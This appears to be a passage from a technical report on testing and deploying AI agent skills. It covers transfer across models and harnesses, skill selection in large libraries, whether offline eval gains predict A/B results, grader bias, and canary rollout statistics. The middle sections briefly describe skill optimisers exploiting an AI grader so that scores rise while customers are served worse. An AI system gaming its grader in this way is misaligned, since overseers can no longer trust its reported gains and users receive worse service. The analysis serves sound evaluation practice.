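Yang and colleagues' transfer tests had more favourable results. They optimised a skill with SkillOpt in one setting and used it in another without further changes. In the table, a "local" skill is one that SkillOpt produced in the new setting. The last column is the moved skill's gain over no skill divided by the local skill's gain.

| Benchmark | Move | No skill (%) | Moved skill (%) | Local skill (%) | Share of local gain |
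|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 82% |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 16% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 25% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 140% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Codex to Claude Code | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 102% |
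| SpreadsheetBench | Claude Code to Codex | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 | 76% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Codex to Claude Code | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 | 10% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Claude Code to Codex | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 | 30% |

They also moved a skill from OlympiadBench to Omni-MATH, another benchmark of competition mathematics, where it raised scores by 3.7 points with GPT-5.4, 1.8 with GPT-5.4-mini and 1.3 with GPT-5.4-nano.

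All eleven moved skills did better than no skill, but the smallest gains are hard to distinguish from noise. The 1.6-point gain in Claude Code amounts to about two mathematics questions. The 3-point gain on SpreadsheetBench with GPT-5.4-nano is much smaller than the spread that Sun and colleagues found between repeated runs with that model.

The spreadsheet skill probably did so well after the move to Claude Code because the workbooks and the grader were the same in both harnesses, so its rules about inspecting workbooks and writing computed values were still correct. Changing the workbooks' layout would have been a harder test of those rules.

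For the same reason, the eleven tests do not show how often a skill will keep working after future changes. Yang and colleagues chose moves between existing products. When they moved a skill between models, it went from the largest model in a family to smaller ones, whereas a company usually replaces its model with a later one. They did not test the effect of renaming a tool's fields or changing a policy. Even if the eleven moves had been a random sample of future changes, eleven successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 24% of changes making a skill worse than having no skill.

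SkillShift-Bench also uses a non-random sample, but it leans in the opposite direction, towards large changes. Chen and colleagues looked for versions with substantial differences and ruled out minor cosmetic updates. GitLab's two versions are about four years apart. A shop that updates its software every month would normally face smaller but more frequent changes.

A change of harness can also affect whether agents use a skill at all. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 177 tasks with 79 real skills and recorded whether they opened the right skill and followed its steps. GLM-5.1 opened the right skill on 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 71% in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 97% in Claude Code and 84% in Codex. GPT-5.5 nearly always opened the skill in both harnesses, but it then followed 62.5% of the required steps in Claude Code and only 49.0% in Codex.

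The study also included one model upgrade, from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. On a combined measure of opening and following skills, Opus 4.7 scored 0.599 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.597 in Claude Code. In Codex, they scored 0.535 and 0.559. The upgrade made little difference, but one pair of similar models is weak evidence about larger upgrades.

The benefit of a skill also varies with the model and harness. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) recounts that SkillsBench's skills raised the pass rate by an average of 16.6 points across 18 combinations of model and harness, but the gain differed widely between combinations. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. However, the paper's own audit found that apparent losses on single tasks can be misleading. It tested a rule that skipped skills wherever the agent already did well without them. The rule seemed to help, but it still seemed to help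 after the labels showing which runs had used skills were shuffled.

### Skills that the agent does not open

One difference between test and live use exists from the first day. In direct-chat tests the model always has the skill, but a live agent may not open it. Let $\ell$ be the share of relevant requests on which the agent does so. If the missed requests are no harder than the others, the live success rate is

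$$V_{\text{live}}=\ell\,V_{\text{loaded}}+(1-\ell)\,V_{\text{none}}.$$

Suppose the shop's agent solves 82% of requests with the new skill loaded and 70% with no skill. If it loads the skill on 80% of requests, it will solve 79.6% overall. If it loads the skill on fewer than two-thirds, it will solve less than the 78% it solved with the old skill, assuming it always loaded the old one.

Liu, Ji and colleagues measured this loss on SkillsBench. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% of tasks when told to load all the right skills, 51.2% when it could choose for itself, and 43.5% when other skills were mixed in, even though there were only about five skills in total. It opened all the right skills in 49% of runs without the extra skills and in 31% with them. When it had to search a collection of 34,000 skills that included the right ones, it passed 40.1%, losing three-quarters of its 20-point gain over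 having no skills. Another model, Kimi K2.5, did about as well when it had to load the skills (38.5%) as when it could choose (38.9%).

Larger libraries make the problem worse. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, kept the right skills installed for 82 SkillsBench tasks and added irrelevant ones from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models opened 73.6% of the skills they needed when there were no extra skills, but only 27.4% when there were 1,000. The share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Libraries of this size are plausible, since an analysis cited in the paper counted 2,179 publicly listed skills on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February.

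Task scores can hide this failure. With 1,000 extra skills, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%, a much smaller drop than in the use of skills. On the 37 tasks used to test Claude Opus 4.6, its score fell from 64.9% to 62.2%, while the share of needed skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. A capable model can often solve a task without the skill, but it may fail if the skill contains something the model can't work out, such as a company's refund limit.

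The models could usually recognise the right skills, picking 73.9% of the needed ones from the same library when they only had to choose skills and not do the task. They had trouble choosing while working on the task, with many other descriptions in view. In an experiment on ten tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the irrelevant skills with meaningless text of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the models opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list was not the main cause. Replacing only the descriptions worked almost as well.

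Skill search makes more mistakes when skills have similar descriptions. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) tested a simple search that ranks skills by how closely their descriptions match the task. The search ranked a right skill first 84.1% of the time in a pool of 100 random skills, but only 70.5% in a pool of five similar ones and 53.4% in a pool of 100 similar ones. A shop with separate skills for refunds, returns and exchanges could therefore find the wrong one ranked first even in a very small library.

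This makes any general limit on library size doubtful. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) estimated that selection accuracy falls to half its maximum at 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. A more recent review, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), describes a study of 38 combinations of task and model in which every skill had helped. Expanding the library to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points. The review warns that this drop is not typical, because the study included only cases where the skills had worked well. Some of that earlier success may also have been luck.

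A separate step that chooses a few skills before the agent starts can recover much of the loss. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's tests with 1,000 extra skills, a model that picked at most five skills in advance brought the share of tasks solved back to 51.6%. It also cut tokens per run by 72%, since the agent no longer had to read the whole list. But on average the agent got only 1.78 of the 2.52 skills it needed, and it couldn't go back for one the first step had missed.

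The shop can measure its own loss by running the 200 test requests with every live skill installed and recording which skills the agent opens. The result applies only to that set of skills. If another team adds a skill for exchanges, the agent may open the refund skill less often, even though nobody has edited it.

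## Does a higher offline score predict a better result for users?

A higher score may not help the support shop's customers, even if the shop keeps its test set clean, reweights it for new kinds of request and corrects it when the refund policy changes. A reply can match the stored answer and still leave the customer's problem unsolved. Adding more test tasks can't show how often this happens, because an offline test doesn't record what customers do next.

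The offline gain of a new version is its test score minus the old version's score. Its online effect is the change it causes in an online outcome, which a team can measure with an A/B test. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when a team can release a change based on its offline gain, without an A/B test. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a Spotify blog post on the same work, Schultzberg notes that this is faster because offline tests take hours, while A/B tests often take days or weeks.

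### Why agreement with people does not settle the matter

Teams usually check a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. High agreement shows that the grader judges replies well, but a release decision depends on whether changes that raise the score also tend to improve the online outcome.

Suppose a new skill makes the shop's agent explain the full refund policy in every reply. The grader and the experts both rate more replies as complete, and the score rises by 3 points. But some customers find the long replies confusing and write again, so fewer problems are solved in one contact. The service gets worse even though the grader's ratings match the experts' ratings.

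Schultzberg separates four questions about an offline test:

| Question | What the evidence compares |
|---|---|
| Does the grader agree with people about a reply? | Single replies |
| Does the test rank different models as people do? | Models |
| Does a change affect users only through the quality that the test measures? | Users within one A/B test |
| Do offline gains predict online effects? | Past changes that have both |

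Only the fourth question concerns the release decision. It is called trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine, where a biomarker can correlate with survival across patients and still fail to predict which treatments prolong life. Schultzberg proves that the answers to the last two questions can differ completely. In one constructed case, every change raises the score and affects users only through the measured quality, but a change is as likely to harm users as to help them, however large the offline gain.

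*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about short texts that explain why a service recommends a film or series. It treats agreement between an AI grader and people as necessary for a benefit to users but not enough to show one. Its team therefore ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members, comparing the explanations with none. With explanations, viewing shifted towards unfamiliar titles by 0.2%. The test showed that the explanations were useful, but because it varied only whether members saw them, it could not show whether higher-scoring explanations would have been more useful.

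### Learning the link from past releases

To learn how well offline gains predict online effects, the shop needs a log of past changes that records both measurements for each change, with their standard errors. A single change can't show whether offline gains usually help customers or happened to do so once.

Sampling error in the two numbers makes a real link look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's main example is an invented support agent. Its online outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a handover to a person or another contact within seven days. The log covers 200 past changes with the following features:

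| | Offline gain | Online effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Variance of true values | 4 | 0.09 |
| Standard error of each measurement | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Variance in the log | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

The true offline gains explain 60% of the variation in true online effects, and the covariance between the two is about 0.465. Unrelated errors add to each variance but leave the covariance unchanged. The explained share is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, so the log and the truth give different figures:

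$$\frac{0.465^2}{5\times 0.18}\approx 0.24,\qquad \frac{0.465^2}{4\times 0.09}\approx 0.60.$$

A team that calculated the correlation from its log without correcting for error would conclude that the offline test explains 24% of the variation, and might abandon a useful test. Schultzberg's correction subtracts the average error variance from each variance in the log, which brings 5 back to 4 and 0.18 back to 0.09.

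The corrected figure is right on average only in large logs, and it can be far off in any single log. In simulations with 200 changes, a true figure of 50% and as much noise as real variation, the corrected estimate was typically wrong by about 17 percentage points and the uncorrected one by about 37. Few teams have even 200 comparable changes. If the shop A/B tested one new skill a month, it would need almost 17 years to collect that many.

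Skill optimisers create a further problem for such a log because a team will usually run A/B tests only on candidates that passed the selection test. Schultzberg shows that this filtering can make the link between offline and live results look stronger than it is. The filter narrows the spread of offline gains, so the usual error variance that the calculation subtracts may exceed the variation that is left. In one example with a true figure of 60%, the repaired calculation gives 100%. A statistical correction exists, but the team must know exactly which rule filtered the log. An optimiser with a fixed acceptance rule provides a record of that rule, but the correction would also have to account for candidates that depend on earlier scores.

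### The rule for releasing, rejecting or testing

With the link in hand, the team can calculate the risk for a new change. Let $x$ be its measured offline gain and $\sigma$ the standard error of that gain. From the log, the team has the average true offline gain $\mu_S$ and online effect $\mu_Y$, their variances $\omega_S^2$ and $\omega_Y^2$, and their covariance $c$, which must be positive. The expected online effect is then

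$$m(x)=\mu_Y+\frac{c}{A}(x-\mu_S),\qquad A=\omega_S^2+\sigma^2,$$

and the actual effect varies around it with variance $v=\omega_Y^2-c^2/A$. The team sets a limit $\alpha$ on the risk that a change it releases has no benefit or does harm. Schultzberg's rule releases the change without an A/B test if $x$ is at least

$$x_{\text{release}}=\mu_S+\left(z\sqrt{v}-\mu_Y\right)\frac{A}{c},$$

where $z$ is 1.28 for a 10% limit. Replacing $z$ with $-z$ gives the threshold for rejection, below which the chance that the change would have helped is at most 10%. Anything in between goes to an A/B test.

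In the example, $A$ is 5 and $v$ is about 0.047, so the rule releases changes above +2.94 points and rejects those below −3.02. It releases 14% of changes and rejects 6%, and the other 80% still need an A/B test. About 5% of the released changes don't help, which is well under the limit, because most released changes are some distance above the threshold.

The same formula shows how the result depends on the strength of the link and the precision of the offline test.

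| Online variation explained | Standard error of the new gain | Release above | Reject below | Share released | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 point | +4.84 | −5.36 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 0.5 points | +2.36 | −2.28 | 18% | 9% |
| 60% | 1 point | +2.94 | −3.02 | 14% | 6% |
| 60% | 2 points | +5.18 | −5.90 | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 1 point | +1.85 | −1.73 | 27% | 16% |

Even if an offline test explains 90% of the variation in online effects, more than half of the changes still need an A/B test. Many changes have online effects so close to zero that even a small remaining uncertainty leaves it unclear whether they help or harm users.

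The support shop's new skill gained 4 points offline, but the standard error of that gain on 200 requests is 2.8 points. If the shop's past releases resembled those in Schultzberg's example, the release threshold would be about 8 points, so the skill would fall short. It would have a 24% chance of not helping customers, compared with 43% before any test. If the shop measured the same 4-point gain on about 1,600 requests, the standard error would fall to 1 point and the risk to 4%. The offline gain has to come from a clean test set, because the score used to select the skill would add the winner's curse to the error.

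The rule depends on four assumptions:

1. The new change comes from the same population as those in the log, with the same link between score and outcome.
2. Errors in the offline and online measurements average zero and are unrelated to each other.
3. The team knows how large those errors are.
4. The true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that the expected online effect rises in a straight line with the offline gain, and the error in the new gain is also normal.

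Schultzberg tested each departure from these assumptions on 2,000 simulated logs, with 200 changes per log and a 10% risk limit. A failure in the last column is a released change that has no benefit or does harm.

| Departure | True share explained | Average estimate | Changes released | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 61% | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| More extreme effects than a normal distribution has | 60% | 61% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
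| Reported standard errors 20% too small | 60% | 34% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Offline and online errors correlated at 0.5 | 60% | 98% | 31.1% | 11.6% |
| One change in five follows a weaker, shifted link | 33% | 34% | 3.9% | 26.2% |

Understated errors only make the rule too cautious. Correlated errors are more dangerous and could arise if the shop graded the same conversations it used to measure the online outcome. The hidden mixture is the worst, because the team gets the overall strength of the link right and still fails on a quarter of its releases.

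A short log adds risk even if every assumption holds. With a 5% limit, 20% of simulated logs with 100 past changes led to a rule whose actual failure rate was above the limit, compared with 6% of logs with 400 changes. An optimiser may also reduce the safety margin. The average failure rate is low because many changes clear the threshold easily, but if a team keeps editing until the score just passes, most of its releases will be near the threshold, where the risk is close to the full 10%.

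### A grader that treats the two versions differently

An AI grader can also make systematic mistakes. If it makes them equally often on both versions, it shrinks every offline gain by the same factor but doesn't change which version scores higher. A grader that is more accurate on one version than on the other can give the worse version the higher score.

In Schultzberg's example, the old version truly gives a good answer on 63% of tasks and the new one on 65%. The grader passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The measured scores are

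$$0.63\times0.90+0.37\times0.05=58.55\%,\qquad 0.65\times0.90+0.35\times0.05=60.25\%,$$

so the true gain of 2 points appears as 1.7. Now suppose the new version writes in a style that the grader recognises less well, and the grader passes only 87% of its good answers. The new score becomes

$$0.65\times0.87+0.35\times0.05=58.30\%.$$

A true improvement of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Adding tasks does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong figure more precise. With a true gain of 1.6 points, such a grader reports a loss 58% of the time at 1,000 tasks per version, and would do so every time with unlimited tasks.

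The bias can also favour the new version. If the grader passed 93% of the new version's good answers, a true gain of only 2 points would be measured as 3.65, enough to clear the +2.94 threshold. Optimised skills seem especially exposed to this, because an optimiser keeps whatever wording raises the grader's score. Schultzberg cites earlier evidence that AI graders favour text from their own model, which is one way this bias can arise.

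A team can look for the bias by having people label answers from both versions, but this takes many labels. People would need to find and label about 1,800 good answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 87% in the share of good answers the grader passes. If the team can show only that the grader's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad answers each differ by at most 3 points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

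### How unlike changes create a false link

Putting every kind of change into one log, as a team with few past releases will be tempted to do, can make the offline score look like a better predictor for skill edits than it is. Suppose the shop's log contains small skill edits and switches to a much better model. The model switches raise both the offline score and the online outcome by several points, while the skill edits barely change either. Across the whole log, high offline gains go with high online effects. But among the skill edits alone, which are what the shop wants to decide about, the offline gain may have no connection with the online effect.

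Schultzberg gives an extreme example with two kinds of change. One kind averages −3 on both the offline and online measures and the other averages +3 on both, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The offline gain explains none of the online variation within either kind, but it seems to explain 81% when both kinds are combined in one log.

A less extreme simulation imitates two kinds of change, prompt edits and model switches. Offline scores explain 72% of the variation in user results for prompt edits but only 2% for model switches. Combining the two gives 27%, which isn't accurate for either. With a 5% risk limit, a release rule based on the combined data released 9.8% of the model switches, and 10.6% of those releases failed. A rule based on model switches alone would have required an offline gain of 13.5 points and sent every switch to an A/B test.

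Schultzberg therefore recommends that teams define the kinds of change before they estimate the link. For the shop, a sensible group might be text edits to one skill with the same target model, harness and grader. Narrow groups contain few changes, so reliable estimates take longer. It is also unclear whether edits by people and by an optimiser should be in the same group. People usually edit a skill to fix a problem that customers had, while an optimiser edits it to raise the score, so the same offline gain may be weaker evidence of a better result for users when it comes from an optimiser.

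### Why some releases still need a random audit

A team that follows the rule stops collecting the data that would show if the rule had stopped working. The shop would run A/B tests only on changes that moved the offline score by between −3.02 and +2.94 points, so it would never learn the online effects of the changes it released on their offline score alone. If large offline gains stopped helping customers, the A/B tests on middling changes might not show it.

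Schultzberg simulates a team that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, offline gains help users only up to a true gain of 2 points, and every further point lowers the expected online effect by 0.08 points. A log might show this pattern after an optimiser had learned to exploit its grader. The team keeps releasing about 19 changes per period without an A/B test, and 31% of them fail, compared with under 6% before. A monitor of the remaining A/B tests detects the change in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

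The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of these releases anyway. This audit doesn't delay a release, because the new version still goes live at once while a small share of users keeps the old one for comparison. When the simulated team audited 40% of these releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods, and went back to testing every change. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run.

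Random choice matters because a team that audits only the releases it doubts will not get a fair picture of the others. Detection took roughly 27 audited releases, and a team that considered 150 skill changes a year would need three and a half years to reach that number. At that pace, it may be better off running an A/B test on every release.

### What real A/B tests show

Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of A/B tests in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. An AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100, and the online outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Changes in the rating explained 2.3% of the variation in effects on clicks. The release threshold was 134 points, which no change could reach on a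 100-point scale, so the rule sent every change to an A/B test.

Noise was not the main reason for the weak link, since both measurements were fairly precise. The grader rated how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to attract clicks. Clear headlines don't necessarily get many clicks, so a weak link is unsurprising. A grader designed to predict clicks might do better. The result shows that the rule can prevent action when the data show no useful link, but it gives little reason to think that offline tests fail in general. The 183 changes fell into ten types with 9 to 27 changes each, too few to establish or rule out a link within any one type.

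Other companies have found much stronger links. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at the video platform Kuaishou that proposes changes to a shopping recommendation system. An AI grader scored written proposals for correctness, meaning technical soundness and fit with the situation, and gave each an overall score. The correctness scores had a correlation of 0.742 with A/B results, and the overall scores had a correlation of 0.668. When a proposal that improved the main business measure was paired with one that worsened it, the first had the higher correctness score 88% of the time.

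A correlation of 0.742 corresponds to 55% of variation explained, before any correction for noise, so it is real evidence that offline grades are of some use. Its precision is hard to judge because Jiang and colleagues do not state how many proposals it covers. With 20 proposals, the 95% interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.89, and with 300 from about 0.69 to 0.79. The grader also had an easier task than a skill grader has. The proposals that helped averaged 7.33 for correctness and those that hurt averaged 3.33, so the set included plainly poor ideas. The candidates at the end of an optimiser's run differ much less because they have all passed a selection test. The grader also read plans for a recommendation system, whereas a skill grader scores an agent's work on tasks.

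*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, by Gupta, Rossell and colleagues at the bank Nubank, describes a case closer to the support shop. The versions of their card-delivery agent with the largest drops in offline failures, about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest rise in customer satisfaction, 37 points above the first version. A version with hardly any offline improvement had almost no online gain. Satisfaction here is a survey score, collected right after a support conversation, for how likely customers are to recommend the service. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human agent rose by 29 points.

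These results support using offline tests to decide what to try next, but they give weaker support for skipping A/B tests on small edits. The first version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could also track orders and reissue cards, and one used a new model. Such large additions would probably raise both offline scores and live results, as in Schultzberg's combined log. The team also used offline scores to drop unpromising versions before launch, so nobody learned whether those versions would have done badly with customers.

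The link between offline scores and satisfaction also differed between Nubank's agents. For debt management, offline failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, failures on two of the graders fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Each agent had different graders, so these points are not strictly comparable, but using one agent's results to predict the other's rise in satisfaction would have been badly wrong. The answer also depends on which online outcome is measured. Gupta and colleagues note that a team can raise satisfaction by passing difficult customers to human staff, which lowers the share of problems the agent solves itself.

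The largest study comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) examine 489 comparisons between a new version of a chat assistant and the existing one, from 27 A/B tests. Their basic offline score comes from a classifier that reads replies to 4,832 fixed test cases and predicts whether the user will return within six hours. They then used past A/B tests to fit a formula that combines this score with other facts known in advance, such as whether the new version uses a more or less capable class of model. The formula predicts a rise or a fall in engagement over seven days, or makes no prediction if the evidence is unclear.

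After fixing the formula, Li and colleagues compared its predictions with 113 new comparisons from eight later A/B tests:

| Comparisons | Method | Predictions | Correct | Wrong direction | No clear online effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 17 |
| All 113 | Fitted formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 17 |
| 78 with the same class of model | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
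| 78 with the same class of model | Fitted formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |

This is the strongest evidence that a team can learn to predict online effects from past A/B tests. It also confirms that applying one score to different kinds of change is risky, since the classifier alone was wrong about nearly every comparison between different classes of model. The last two rows are more relevant to optimised skills, which leave the target model unchanged. In those rows, the formula hardly improved on the classifier. It never predicted an effect in the wrong direction, but 17 of its 42 predictions were for changes with no clear online effect, and it missed 8 of the 33 clear effects.

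Five other offline tests that teams at Meta were using, including AI graders and rule-based checks, did worse than the fitted approach. Li and colleagues compared them on another set of 157 comparisons, using a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of clear effects found. The five tests scored between 0 and 46.7, and the version of the fitted approach in that comparison scored 72.4.

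Meta's outcome measure would mislead the support shop, because it counts a user who returns within six hours as a success, while the shop counts a customer who has to return as a failure. Li and colleagues warn that engagement is different from users' welfare. They use the predictions to choose which versions to A/B test, and base the launch decision on the test results and human review.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 completed A/B tests and found no dependable link. None of the correlations it presents was statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons, and some changed sign between the two phases of the project. On one benchmark, the total score correlated more strongly with the number of suggestions developers dismissed (rank correlations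 of 0.84 and 0.60 in the two phases) than with the number they accepted (0.25 and 0.05). A model that makes more suggestions could produce this pattern.

Most of these comparisons had only 8 to 10 usable A/B tests per phase, so a moderately strong link could easily have gone undetected. One benchmark did show a pattern in both phases. It estimates which suggestions developers will accept or reject, and versions with a better ratio had fewer dismissals.

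The surrounding software can also affect the result. In one of the Copilot team's A/B tests, dismissed suggestions per user rose by 12%. In another, run with the same trained model after the team had changed how the editor presents suggestions, they fell by 10%. An offline score for the model alone would have been identical in both tests. Neither figure is significant after allowing for the twelve outcomes measured.

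*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) also reports a negative result, in this case for recommendation systems. One training method improved several offline measures, but its effects on the main engagement outcomes were small and not significant.

### Evidence on optimised skills

No published study seems to have compared offline gains with online effects across a set of optimised skills. Nubank used the optimiser GEPA to improve its graders' instructions, while its staff improved the agent's instructions. Meta's A/B tests included changes to system prompts, which resemble skill edits, but Li and colleagues do not report those changes separately.

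Studies of skills themselves have not measured the effect on live users. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) examines how revisions to published skills affect agents, using 21 models. In a sandbox, agents with the revised skills took the required action more often, and graders who did not know which version they were judging found the final results modestly better. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares GEPA and SkillOpt on 250 mathematics test problems with a DeepSeek model. GEPA raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while SkillOpt's gain during selection shrank to 0.4 points on the test problems. Both studies test only whether a change carries over to new tasks.

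The nearest case with real users is *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites a chatbot's prompt after studying its live conversations. Each cycle produces up to three new prompts that pass a clinical review. The team tests them against the current prompt for about 48 hours and measures how many users return the next day. It excludes prompts that do worse on offline checks for safety and flattery, then adopts the one with the largest gain in next-day returns, if any. The choice therefore doesn't rely on an offline score to predict retention, though the largest of several measured gains is still partly due to luck.

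A log for skills would be harder to build than one for prompts that apply to every conversation. Suppose disputes make up 20% of the shop's requests and the agent opens its refund skill on 80% of them. A 4-point gain on the requests where it opens the skill would then add 0.64 points overall, even if every extra correct reply solves a customer's problem. That is barely twice the standard error of the A/B tests in Schultzberg's example, so the shop would often struggle to measure the online result in each pair.

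## How should a new skill be introduced to live traffic?

Some effects of a skill appear only when real customers use it, so the support shop has to deploy a new skill before knowing whether it helps. The usual approach is a staged rollout, which limits how many customers a bad skill reaches before someone stops it. The stages differ in what they can reveal, and results from a small early stage can look reassuring while the skill is doing harm.

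### What each stage can reveal

The shop can start with a replay, in which the agent handles recorded requests with the new skill. This puts no customer at risk and shows crashes, missing scripts and large changes in what the agent does. However, the recordings contain tool responses only for the calls the agent made at the time. If the agent checks a courier's record under the new skill that it didn't check under the old one, the replay has no recorded response to use.

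A shadow run uses live requests instead. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes it as logging a new version's outputs on live traffic without serving them to users. The agent works with current orders, tools and load, so the shop may discover a renamed field or a slow script. But the harness has to block the new skill's actions, or a customer could get two refunds. If the harness tells the agent that the refund succeeded, the agent's next steps depend on a guess about what the refund tool would have done.

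Like a replay, a shadow run can't show how customers would reply to the new skill. If the skill asks for a photo of a damaged parcel, the customer never sees the question. The copied traffic can also cause problems. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software, notes that a test system and a live system can distort each other's performance if they share a cache.

A canary release is the first stage in which the new skill serves customers and its actions take effect. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a framework based on theory and simulation, Lonkar (2026) suggests limiting the tools, the number of tool calls, the data and the budget as well as the share of traffic. If one request in 1,000 led to a wrong refund of 10,000 dollars, a 1% canary would cost the shop about 5,000 dollars a day. A refund limit of 100 dollars would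 reduce that to 50 dollars. For agents that change records, Lonkar suggests that a shadow run or human approval of actions may be better than live execution. A 1% canary would bring the shop about 100 refund disputes a day, few enough for staff to approve each refund.

An A/B test then measures the online outcome, such as a problem solved without a second contact within seven days. Google regards a canary as effectively an A/B test, though they differ mainly in size and purpose. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends looking only for obvious harm at 1% of traffic, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaving finer comparisons to later stages. Strong offline evidence might justify skipping the A/B test in some cases, as explained in the previous section.

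Gradually increasing a new skill's share of traffic to 100% can reveal effects that depend on scale. If the new skill passes 2% more customers to human staff, a 1% canary sends them 10 extra people a day, while a full release sends 1,000. The same staff serve customers who have the old skill, so a longer queue may worsen the results of both versions without showing a difference between them. For this reason, Google advises teams to check absolute targets as well as comparing the two versions.

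During the canary and the A/B test, the shop should keep each customer, or at least each conversation, on one version. Google points out that when a client's first request goes to the new version and the second to the old one, the first response may change the second request. A customer confused by the new skill could then complain while using the old one, and the shop would count the failure against the wrong version. Customers who return within seven days also need the same version, because their return is part of the outcome.

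### How many requests a comparison needs

Offline, the shop could run both skills on the same requests and count fixes and breaks. Live, each customer gets only one version, so the shop has to compare two separate groups. For a usual 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_0$ to $p_1$, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

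requests. Detecting a rise from 78% to 82% took about 780 requests with the paired offline test. It takes about 1,570 in each group here. The table gives figures for other changes at 50,000 requests a day, with a control group as large as the canary.

| Change to detect | Requests per group | Days with a 1% canary | Days with a 10% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved requests fall from 80% to 70% | 290 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
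| Solved requests fall from 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Solved requests fall from 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Serious errors rise from 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,900 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Serious errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 47 | 4.7 |

A one-day 1% canary has 500 requests per group. The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 points either way. The shop would detect a 2-point fall only about 12% of the time, so finding no significant drop would prove very little. Even if serious errors had doubled to 0.2%, the shop would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

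It is safer to decide in advance how large a fall would be tolerable and to continue only if the interval excludes a fall that large. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the two skills are equally good, ruling out a 2-point fall takes about 6,300 requests per group, so the shop has to wait about as long as it would to detect a fall of that size.

Advice on canaries often gives a percentage and a duration but not the amount of traffic. Commey recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. That would give the support shop between 2,500 and 10,000 requests and a 41% to 93% chance of detecting a 2-point fall. A shop with 1,000 requests a day would collect only 50 to 200, and the interval around its estimate would be 8 to 16 points either way.

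The shop needs fewer canary requests if it compares the canary with all the remaining traffic instead of an equally large group, because the control group's result is then almost exact. Detecting the 2-point fall this way takes about 3,400 canary requests, or 7 days.

The shop can also compare results only on requests the skill is meant for. If the share of disputes solved falls from 70% to 60% and nothing else changes, the overall share of requests solved falls from 80% to 78%, because disputes are a fifth of traffic. Detecting the fall among disputes takes about 350 disputes per group, which a 1% canary collects in three and a half days. The shop should identify disputes by the customer's first message. If it counted only conversations in which the agent opened the skill, a new skill description could change which conversations were compared.

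Repeated requests from the same person lengthen the canary, just as related test questions widen the margin of error offline. If each customer sends three requests whose results have a correlation of 0.3, the shop needs 1.6 times as many requests, and the 13-day canary takes 21 days.

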